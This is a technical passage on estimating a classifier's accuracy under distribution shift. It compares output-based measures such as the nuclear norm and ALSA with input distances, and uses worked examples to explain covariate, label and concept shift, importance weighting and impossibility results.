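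### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons mostly leave out distances between inputs. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) explain that these distances often don't track accuracy consistently, and that some of the methods take a lot of computation because they need the training data. They compared 12 measures of a classifier's outputs instead.

The best of these was the nuclear norm, which is computed from a table of the classifier's probabilities with one row per input and one column per class. It is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how much the table varies along independent directions, divided by the largest possible sum. It is high when the classifier is confident and spreads its answers over the classes. With four inputs and two classes, it is 1 if the classifier is certain of every answer and gives each class twice,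 0.71 if it is certain that all four inputs belong to the same class, and 0.5 if every probability is one half. Average confidence is 1 in both of the first two cases.

Averaged over four groups of image datasets and several networks, the R² between measure and accuracy was 0.984 for the nuclear norm, 0.971 for COT (Lu and colleagues' transport method), 0.891 for thresholded confidence and 0.865 for DoC. The lines behind these values were fitted and scored on the same points. Deng and colleagues also plotted new kinds of shift, and sketches and other real datasets lay close to the nuclear-norm line fitted on corruptions.

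Deng and colleagues made some classes rarer than others in the test sets. When the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one, the nuclear norm and COT became less reliable, while average confidence and DoC still followed accuracy closely.

Two of the networks were versions of CLIP, which learns from large collections of captioned images and can classify pictures without training on the task. CLIP has no labelled source dataset in the usual sense, so an engineer would have to decide what to measure distances from. Measures of the model's outputs still worked. For one CLIP model on corrupted ImageNet pictures, R² was 0.989 for the nuclear norm and 0.931 for DoC.

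*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier's logits, the scores it computes before turning them into probabilities. The method places reference points among the logits of labelled source examples and learns how likely an answer is to be correct near each point. It then averages these probabilities over the target to forecast accuracy, so it needs no reference domains. The table gives the MAE in percentage points on some of the paper's tests.

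| Target | Average confidence | DoC | Thresholded confidence | COT | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 6.57 | 6.44 | 2.28 | 3.18 | 4.18 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 9.46 | 7.80 | 3.85 | 2.41 | 6.56 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 3.63 | 2.68 | 0.75 | 9.57 | 3.22 |
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 13.27 | 13.44 | 13.63 | 4.96 | 3.09 |
| Office-31 | 38.67 | 34.47 | 41.55 | 11.40 | 7.77 |
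| Citation network, later years | 9.06 | 3.67 | 25.31 | 12.09 | 1.30 |

No method is best in every row, and the methods differ most where the shift is severe. On Office-31, methods based on confidence alone were off by 34 to 42 points, which shows that DoC's success on ImageNet does not generalize to all datasets.

The citation network is the only dataset on which Liu and colleagues include a method that measures how far the target data differ from the source. The method, GNNEvaluator, learns from simulated networks how such differences affect accuracy. Its average error was 10.97 points, lower than thresholded confidence's and COT's but eight times ALSA's. Its forecasts correlated at −0.23 with the true accuracies, so later years with higher forecasts tended to have lower accuracy.

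In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine the classifier with CLIP, a large pretrained model. They run CLIP on the target images, rescale its probabilities to be as close as possible to the classifier's, and average the two models' outputs, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. The predicted error is the share of images on which the classifier's agreement with this average falls below a cut-off set on labelled source data. Over 18 test sets, the MAE was 6.53 points, compared with 6.72 for COTT, the thresholded version of COT. With SigLIP in place of CLIP, it was 7.32, so the gain depends on the choice of pretrained model. All the rival methods in this comparison start from the classifier's own behaviour, and none measures a distance between source and target inputs.

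For images, distances between inputs or features now predict accuracy drops less well than measures of the classifier's outputs. Most of the direct evidence comes from a 2021 comparison by Guillory and colleagues, because the newer image studies do not retest PAD or the Fréchet distance. Optimal transport remains competitive, but COT and COTT apply it to predicted probabilities and class proportions rather than to inputs or features.

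The ranking of methods is less settled for text. In Elsahar and Gallé's tests on product reviews, PAD* did slightly better than confidence. Liu and colleagues also tested Amazon reviews, where ALSA was off by about 1 point and DoC by 2 to 3, but they did not include PAD* or a word-frequency divergence.

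## Why forecasts fail under covariate, label and concept shift

A line that converts distance into accuracy points works as long as the target differs from the source in the same way the reference domains do. The accuracy drop splits exactly into two parts, which shows why the line fails on other targets.

### The two parts of an accuracy drop

Write p(x) and q(x) for how often the input x occurs in the source and target domains. Write e(x) for the probability that the classifier is wrong on x in the source domain, and e′(x) for that probability in the target domain. These probabilities need not be 0 or 1, because two patients with identical records can have different illnesses. The source error S(h) is the sum of p(x)e(x) over all inputs, and the target error T(h) is the sum of q(x)e′(x). Adding and subtracting the sum of q(x)e(x) gives

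T(h) − S(h) = Σ (q(x) − p(x)) e(x) + Σ q(x) (e′(x) − e(x)).

The left side is the accuracy drop. The first sum, the input part, weights the change in density at each input by the source error there. The second sum, the rule part, averages the change in error at each input over the target distribution. A fixed classifier gives the same answer to the same input in both domains, so its error at an input can change only if the label probabilities there change.

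Suppose a classifier of reviews gets 5% of long reviews and 20% of short ones wrong, and 80% of the source reviews are long. Its source error is 8%. In the target domain, only 40% of reviews are long, and the classifier gets 10% of those wrong because the same wording more often goes with a low rating. Its error on short reviews is still 20%, so its target error is 16%. The change in review length accounts for 0.4 × (20 − 5) = 6 points of the increase, and the change in how wording relates to ratings accounts for 0.4 × (10 − 5) = 2 points.

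A distance between inputs depends on p and q but not on e or e′, so it carries no information about the rule part. For the input part, it measures how much density has moved but not whether it moved to inputs the classifier gets wrong. The input part is at most half the variation distance times the gap between the highest and lowest values of e(x). In the example, this limit is 0.4 × 15 = 6 points, and the shift reaches it. If the classifier were equally accurate on long and short reviews, the input part would be 0 at any distance.

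The split is not unique. One can also weight the change in density by the target error and average the change in error over the source, which is equally exact but gives 4 points for each part. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid the choice by comparing error rates on a shared distribution. Its density is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is large only where both domains have many inputs. The drop then has three parts:

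1. the change in error from source inputs to shared inputs, under the source rule
2. the change in error on the shared inputs when the target rule replaces the source rule
3. the change in error from shared inputs to target inputs, under the target rule

In the example, 64% of the shared reviews are long, and the three parts of the accuracy drop are 2.4, 3.2 and 2.4 points. The method needs labelled target examples, so it can explain a drop but not forecast it. Cai and colleagues motivate the method with an employment classifier that is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. If the first part of that drop is large, an agency can give more weight to the West Virginians who resemble Maryland's population. If the second is large, it needs new labels or new features from Maryland.

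### Covariate shift: a large harmless shift and a small harmful one

Under covariate shift, the labeling rule stays the same, so none of the accuracy drop comes from a change in the rule. This is the best case for predicting the drop from a distance between inputs, but even here a larger distance can go with a smaller drop.

Suppose a classifier reads chest X-rays from three types of scanner. It misclassifies 2% of the images from scanners A and B and 40% of those from portable bedside scanners. The table shows the source hospital and three others. The probability that an image of a given kind shows disease is the same at all four hospitals.

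| Hospital | A | B | Portable | Variation distance from source | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0 | 3.9% |
| First | 5% | 90% | 5% | 1.7 | 3.9% |
| Second | 80% | 5% | 15% | 0.2 | 7.7% |
| Third | 5% | 5% | 90% | 1.7 | 36.2% |

The first hospital has swapped one well-understood scanner for another, which produces a distance close to the maximum of 2 and no drop in accuracy. The second has a few more portable scanners, which produces a small distance and a drop of 3.8 points. The third is as far from the source as the first, but its accuracy drops by 32.3 points. A domain classifier that recognises the scanner type would have a PAD equal to the variation distance in each row, so PAD also fails to predict the drop. Elsahar and Gallé's markers are a pure example of the shift in the first row, since they change every text without changing any error.

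The distance would predict the accuracy drop well if new hospitals always differed by having more portable scanners, as it did within a single family of image corruptions.

### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, importance weighting can calculate target error directly from labelled source data, without reference domains or a fitted line. It gives each source example the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x) and averages the weighted mistakes, so an input that is three times as common in the target counts three times. For the second hospital, the weights are 0.89 for scanner A, 1 for B and 3 for portable scanners, and the weighted error is 1.6 + 0.1 + 6 = 7.7%, which is exactly the true error. For the first hospital, the weights are very uneven (0.06 for A and 18 for B), but the weighted error is still 3.9%. Importance weighting works here, unlike the distance, because it uses the source labels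 to find where the classifier makes mistakes.

Lipton and colleagues credit Shimodaira with proposing importance weights in 2000 as a way to retrain a model for a new distribution. A domain classifier trained on equal numbers of source and target inputs can estimate these weights. If it gives an input a probability π of coming from the target, the input's weight is π/(1 − π). Proxy A-distance (PAD) uses only this classifier's error rate, so it discards the individual probabilities that importance weighting needs.

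The method requires that every kind of input in the target also occur in the source. Suppose a fourth hospital takes 60% of its images with scanner A, 5% with B, 5% with portable scanners and 30% with D, a new scanner that the source hospital never used. The known scanners contribute 3.3 percentage points of error. The classifier's error on D could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the target error lies between 3.3% and 33.3%. The weighted average is 3.3%, the lowest possible value, because the source has no images from D and so no mistakes on them.

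The estimate is also unreliable when the overlap is small. If D made up 0.1% of the source images, each image from D would have a weight of 300. A sample of 5,000 labelled source images would include about five from D, and each one misclassified would add 6 percentage points to the estimated target error. By a standard approximation, the 5,000 weighted images would give an estimate only about as precise as one from 55 labelled target images.

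Source and target datasets of photographs usually overlap very little. For the Office-31 pairs with a PAD of 1.97 or more, the domain classifier is wrong on fewer than 1 image in 100, so nearly all target images have enormous weights or none. A small H-divergence does not guarantee usable weights. In the earlier example of 100 strips, the HΔH-divergence was 0.04, but no target input could occur in the source.

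The covariate shift assumption is hard to use when inputs are as varied as images or text. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that if there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples. Almost any labelling of the two samples is then consistent with covariate shift. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples needed to learn the target task grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even if a classifier from a small known class is perfect on the target. They also describe settings in which most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are easier to obtain.

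### Label shift: the same distance for a gain and a loss

Suppose a classifier for two classes is right on 95% of inputs from class 1 and on 75% of inputs from class 2. If the source contains both classes in equal numbers, source accuracy is 85%. Under label shift the inputs within each class stay the same, so the two class accuracies stay the same too, and only their weights change:

- With 80% class 1 and 20% class 2, accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 75 = 91%.
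- With 20% class 1 and 80% class 2, accuracy is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 75 = 79%.

Accuracy rises by 6 points on the first target and falls by 6 points on the second, even though both targets are the same distance from the source, whether measured by H-divergence or by the Wasserstein distance of order 1.

To prove this, let F₁(A) and F₂(A) be the probabilities that an input from class 1 and class 2, respectively, falls in a set A. The source gives A the probability 0.5F₁(A) + 0.5F₂(A). The first target gives it 0.8F₁(A) + 0.2F₂(A), which is higher by 0.3(F₁(A) − F₂(A)). The second gives it 0.2F₁(A) + 0.8F₂(A), which is lower by the same amount. H-divergence is twice the largest absolute difference in probability over the sets that classifiers in H pick out, so both targets have the same H-divergence from the source, 0.3 times the H-divergence between the two classes.

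In its dual form, the Wasserstein distance W1 is the largest difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's average on one distribution and its average on the other. For any such function f, f's average on the first target exceeds its average on the source by 0.3 times the difference between its averages on the two classes. For the second target, the difference from the source has the same size but the opposite sign. Because −f is also 1-Lipschitz, the largest difference is the same for both targets, so W1 between the source and either target is 0.3 times the W1 distance between the classes.

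The HΔH-divergence, the variation distance and the maximum mean discrepancy are also the same for both targets, since each depends only on the size of the difference between the distributions. A forecast computed from any of them is therefore the same for both targets, so it misses at least one of the two drops by 6 points or more. The KL divergence and the Fréchet distance can differ between the targets, but this does not help, because a second classifier with accuracies of 75% and 95% would have the opposite drops on the same two targets, while a divergence computed on the raw inputs would be unchanged.

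For two classes, the drop in accuracy equals the change in class 2's share times the gap between the class accuracies, here 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. If a classifier is right on 85% of each class, its accuracy stays the same however far the proportions move. The same distance can therefore accompany a gain, a loss or no change in accuracy, so the forecaster also has to know the direction of the shift and the accuracy on each class.

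### Re-estimating the class proportions

The classifier's answers on the target contain the missing direction. In the example, it answers "class 1" for 60% of source inputs, 81% of the first target's inputs and 39% of the second's. Lipton and colleagues show how to recover the true class proportions from such figures. They call the method black box shift estimation, because it uses only the classifier's answers. Extended by a last step that forecasts accuracy, it works as follows:

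1. On held-out source data, measure how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. This table is the confusion matrix. Here it contains 95% and 5% for class 1, and 25% and 75% for class 2.
2. On the unlabelled target, measure how often the classifier gives each answer.
3. Find the class proportions that would produce those answers. If r is the share of class 1, then 0.81 = 0.95r + 0.25(1 − r), so r = 0.8.
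4. Multiply each class's accuracy by its new share and add the results, which gives 91%.

Step 3 assumes label shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The distribution of the classifier's predictions within each class then stays the same too, so the source confusion matrix still applies.

For the second target, step 3 gives r = (0.39 − 0.25)/0.7 = 0.2, and the forecast accuracy is 79%. If the class accuracies are known exactly, the standard errors with 1,000 target inputs are about 1.5 points for the answer share, 2.2 points for r and 0.4 points for the forecast accuracy. No distance-based forecast in the earlier comparisons was nearly as precise, and this method needs no reference domains.

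The method also requires that every class in the target occur in the source and that the confusion matrix be invertible, so that only one set of proportions fits the answers. The method allows the classifier to be biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated. With two classes, the matrix is invertible unless the two class accuracies add up to exactly 100%, in which case the classifier answers "class 1" equally often for both classes. The divisor in step 3 is the sum of the class accuracies minus 1, which is 0.7 here. With accuracies of 60% and 50%, the divisor would be 0.1, so a 1-point error in the answer share would become a 10-point error in the estimated class share.

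Rare classes also make the estimate unreliable. The pneumonia detector flagged 0.1% of patients in August, when 0.1% had pneumonia, and 5% in January. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true January rate is above 5%, because a model trained when the disease was rare tends to miss uncertain cases. If the detector finds 80% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 0.02% of healthy patients, which is consistent with both August figures, step 3 gives a January rate of 6.2%. The detector's error then rises from 0.04% to about 1.3%. But 10,000 X-rays from August would include only ten cases of pneumonia from which to estimate the 80%. Changing that figure by one standard error in either direction gives January rates between 5.4% and 7.4%.

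Epidemiologists used the same correction as early as 1966. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes two variants. One builds the confusion matrix from the classifier's probabilities instead of its predicted classes. The other searches for the class proportions that make the predicted probabilities on the target data most likely. It treats those probabilities as correct, so it depends on the classifier being well calibrated.

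Under label shift, the class proportions have changed if and only if the proportions of the classifier's predictions have changed. Lipton and colleagues turn this into a statistical test. On MNIST, it detected shift much better than a test on the raw images and almost as well as a test that used the target's true labels.

Step 3 can sometimes show that the label-shift assumption is false. If the classifier answered "class 1" for 97% of target inputs, r would be 103%, which is impossible, so something other than the class proportions must have changed. But a share between 25% and 95% is consistent with label shift even when the true cause is different, and the forecast can then be badly wrong. COT's estimate can also be badly wrong when the class proportions change and the method doesn't account for it.

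### Concept shift: no distance, any drop

Suppose a classifier predicts from age, schooling and occupation whether a person earns more than $50,000. A second state has the same mix of people but lower wages, so 12% of its people earn less than $50,000 although people with the same records in the first state earn more. If the classifier was right about those people in the first state, its accuracy is 12 points lower in the second. The input distributions are identical, so every distance between them is 0, whether measured on the raw inputs or on any network's features. The whole drop comes from the change in how income depends on the inputs.

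Methods that use the classifier's outputs fail here too. The classifier gives the same inputs the same answers and confidence, so the difference of confidences is 0, COT's estimate doesn't change, and the disagreement discrepancy is 0 for every critic. A label-aware distance such as OTDD could detect the change, but it needs target labels, which the forecaster lacks.

A network can also create concept shift in its own features when the raw inputs have none. In the shifted intervals example by Zhao and colleagues, transforming the inputs gives each point opposite true classes in the two domains. Any classifier that uses the transformed inputs is therefore wrong at each point in exactly one of the domains. Its source and target errors add up to 100%, so better source accuracy means worse target accuracy.

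Zhao and colleagues use this to derive a bound on target error that does not contain the ideal joint error λ. The bound is the sum of the source error, a divergence between the two domains' inputs, and the average difference between their labelling rules, taken over whichever domain gives the smaller average. The last term is 0 under covariate shift, like the rule part of the decomposition, and 1 in the transformed example.

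Aligning features, so that they have the same distribution in both domains, is provably harmful whenever the class proportions differ. The source and target errors of any classifier on those features must then add up to at least half the JS divergence between the two sets of class proportions. For a balanced source and a target with 80% in class 1, this minimum is only 3.7%, but a simpler argument raises it to 30%. The classifier predicts class 1 for the same share s of inputs in both domains. Its source error is at least the gap between s and 50%, its target error is at least the gap between s and 80%, and the two gaps add up to at least 30 points. A classifier with 2% source error therefore has a target error of at least 28%, even though the distance between the feature distributions is 0. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes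 that methods which align features while minimising source error are fundamentally flawed when the class proportions differ.

Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on pairs of the digit collections MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose class proportions differ. Target accuracy rose quickly during the first ten or so iterations and then slowly fell, although source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, though the experiment does not separate the effect of class proportions from other problems with long adversarial training. Such training reduces PAD, so a forecaster can see PAD fall while target accuracy gets worse.

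### Impossibility results

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that in some cases no method can tell a harmless shift from a harmful one, however closely it examines the data. They consider three assumptions: the HΔH-divergence is small, λ is small, and covariate shift holds.

Their central construction, with concrete numbers, goes as follows. Source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. All belong to class 1 except those between 0.1 and 0.3, which belong to class 0. Among the threshold classifiers, the one with its cut-off at 0.3 has the lowest source error, 10%, because its only mistakes lie between 0 and 0.1. The target inputs all lie between 0 and 0.1, and there are two possibilities for their labels:

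- If they belong to class 1, as in the source, the classifier gets every one of them wrong. Importance weighting correctly forecasts an error of 100%.
- If they belong to class 0, the classifier gets every one of them right. Importance weighting again forecasts 100%.

The source data and the unlabelled target inputs are identical in the two cases, and the HΔH-divergence is 1.8 in both. The second case appears to violate covariate shift, but a small change removes the violation. Between 0 and 0.1, the source inputs are placed only on the odd-numbered points of a very fine grid, and the target inputs only on the even-numbered points. No input in that range then occurs in both domains, so covariate shift holds whatever the target labels are. λ is also small in both cases, at 0.2 and 0.1. A forecaster has the same data in both cases and must give the same answer, which will be off by at least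 50 points in one of them.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues state the result for learning instead of forecasting. Any classifier learned from these data has target errors under the two labellings that add up to 100%, so one is at least 50%. Covariate shift and a small λ therefore don't guarantee a low target error unless the divergence is also small. In a second theorem, the fine grid covers the whole interval, every source point is in class 0, and the target points are either all in class 0 or all in class 1. The divergence is then close to 0 and covariate shift holds, but the data again fit two opposite labellings. A small divergence and a small λ together do guarantee a low target error, by the bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, even without covariate shift. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues therefore call covariate shift "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting.

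These are worst cases, built on grids that no natural dataset resembles. Garg and colleagues make a more general argument that needs no such grids. Suppose two different target rules are both consistent with the source data, the target inputs and one's assumptions. Consider the classifier that answers "class 1" wherever the first rule gives class 1 a higher probability than the second does, and "class 0" elsewhere. Its accuracy under the first rule exceeds its accuracy under the second by the average absolute difference between the two rules' probabilities for class 1. Because both rules fit the data, no method can tell from the data which accuracy is right. A method can therefore estimate the accuracy of every classifier only if the assumptions narrow the possible rules down to one. Covariate shift with full overlap meets this requirement, as does label shift under the conditions described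 above.

Assuming covariate shift and assuming label shift give different accuracy forecasts for the same data, so no method is right under both. Garg and colleagues show this for two overlapping bell-shaped classes. It also holds in the example with class accuracies of 95% and 75%. Suppose the input is a test result, positive or negative, and the classifier answers "class 1" when it is positive. The result is positive for 60% of the source and 81% of the target. Under label shift, accuracy rises from 85% to 91%. Under covariate shift, a positive result still means class 1 in 79.2% of cases and a negative one still means class 2 in 93.8%, so accuracy falls to 0.81 × 79.2% + 0.19 × 93.8% = 81.9%. If the true cause is label shift, an engineer who uses importance weighting, which assumes covariate shift, would forecast a drop of 3.1 points instead of a gain of 6. If 39% of the target results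 were positive instead, the engineer would forecast a gain of 3.1 points when accuracy drops by 6.

### How often each shift occurs

Rosenfeld and Garg defended their bound by arguing that labels in real data are not chosen to make forecasts fail. If real shifts keep the labelling rule nearly fixed, the impossibility results describe cases that hardly ever arise. Whether real shifts do this is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the kind of data.

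In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied Cai and colleagues' three-part decomposition to tables of census and traffic records. In 169 pairs of places or years, accuracy fell by more than 8 points from one to the other. A change in the rule relating features to labels accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of these pairs. The table shows the eight pairs they describe in detail. Its last column gives the R² between source and target accuracy across 22 learning algorithms with 200 settings each. When R² is high, models that do better on the source usually do better on the target.

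| Prediction task | Source and target | Accuracy drop | Share due to changed rule | R² across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Income | California, South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Moving home | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips | New York, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
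| Road accidents | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly young, mostly older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last pair is artificial. Liu, Wang and colleagues built it by resampling Californians by age, because changed rules dominated almost all of their natural shifts between places. Covariate shift alone lowers accuracy by 11 points in this pair. But for the taxi classifier, the change in inputs accounts for none of the 16.1-point drop, so a distance between the two cities' trips could predict the drop only by coincidence.

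These results also count against Mishra and Liu's assumption that the classifier does no worse on the target where the domains overlap. The changed-rule share in the table measures how much worse it does on inputs that both domains share. The assumption is easier to defend for images, which Mishra and Liu used in most of their tests.

The 87.2% figure covers only accuracy drops above 8 points, and smaller drops may have a different mix of causes. Most of the tasks come from one American census survey, and the shares depend on the model and on how the decomposition divides the drop. Still, the figure would have to overstate concept shift by a lot for concept shift to be rare in this kind of data.

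Whether a shift counts as a changed rule also depends on which features the table includes. When Liu, Wang and colleagues added English-speaking ability to the income data, the accuracy drop from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points. Part of what had looked like a changed rule was a change in an input missing from the classifier's data. Adding a feature can never reduce the variation distance between two domains, and English ability surely differs between these two, so the distance rose, or at least did not fall, while the accuracy drop shrank. A forecast line fitted without the new feature would have the wrong slope once it was added.

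The reply is more plausible for images and text. Liu, Wang and colleagues conjecture that pixels and words usually contain most of the information needed to determine the label, whereas tables leave out causes such as diet or local economic conditions. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) makes the same contrast, and explains it by the fact that humans label images consistently. That study covers 7,650 shifts between places in census data, but neither paper measures how often the labelling rule changes for images. Medical scans are a likely exception, since hospitals can follow different diagnostic conventions.

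Even if the labelling rule for images stays fixed, that only partly solves the problem of forecasting accuracy drops from distances. It removes the drop caused by changes in the rule, but not the drop caused by changes in the inputs, which depends on where the classifier errs. The rule presumably stayed nearly fixed in Guillory and colleagues' natural ImageNet shifts, since people recognise a sketched dog as a dog, but the proxy A-distance (PAD) and the Fréchet distance still forecast the drops poorly. Importance weighting would be the right tool for a change in inputs alone, but it needs the two datasets to overlap, and sketches and photographs hardly do.

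The most favourable evidence for forecasting from input distances comes from a social science study, *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024), which analysed 680 replications of 25 experimental findings at 65 sites. Adjusting for participants' age, gender, education and similar traits did not account for the differences between sites, so it was wrong to assume covariate shift alone. But on a common standardised scale, the relationship between traits and outcomes often changed less than the traits themselves. An input distance could therefore limit how large the unobserved change in that relationship might be. Prediction intervals based on that limit contained the target site's result about as often as they should, and were much shorter than worst-case intervals.

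Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small random factors shift the whole population without favouring any direction. They restrict the model to studies whose organisers try to copy one another, and say it may fail if, for example, one site recruits university students and another recruits middle-aged participants. They study the size of an experimental effect, not a classifier's accuracy. A hospital group that installs one classifier at 20 similar clinics might expect the same pattern, and could test for it at the clinics that have labels, but a company that uses an income model trained in California in Puerto Rico has no reason to expect it.

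A small labelled sample from the target can be used to estimate accuracy there, whether the inputs, the class proportions or the labelling rule changed. With 250 examples and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 2.5 points. Liu, Wang and colleagues also retrained models after adding 250 labelled people from the target to the 20,000 Californians in the income data. They chose the 250 either at random or from the group whose labelling rule appeared to have changed most. For one of their models, that group consisted largely of women over 30 with college degrees who worked full time in occupations such as management, finance, law and education.
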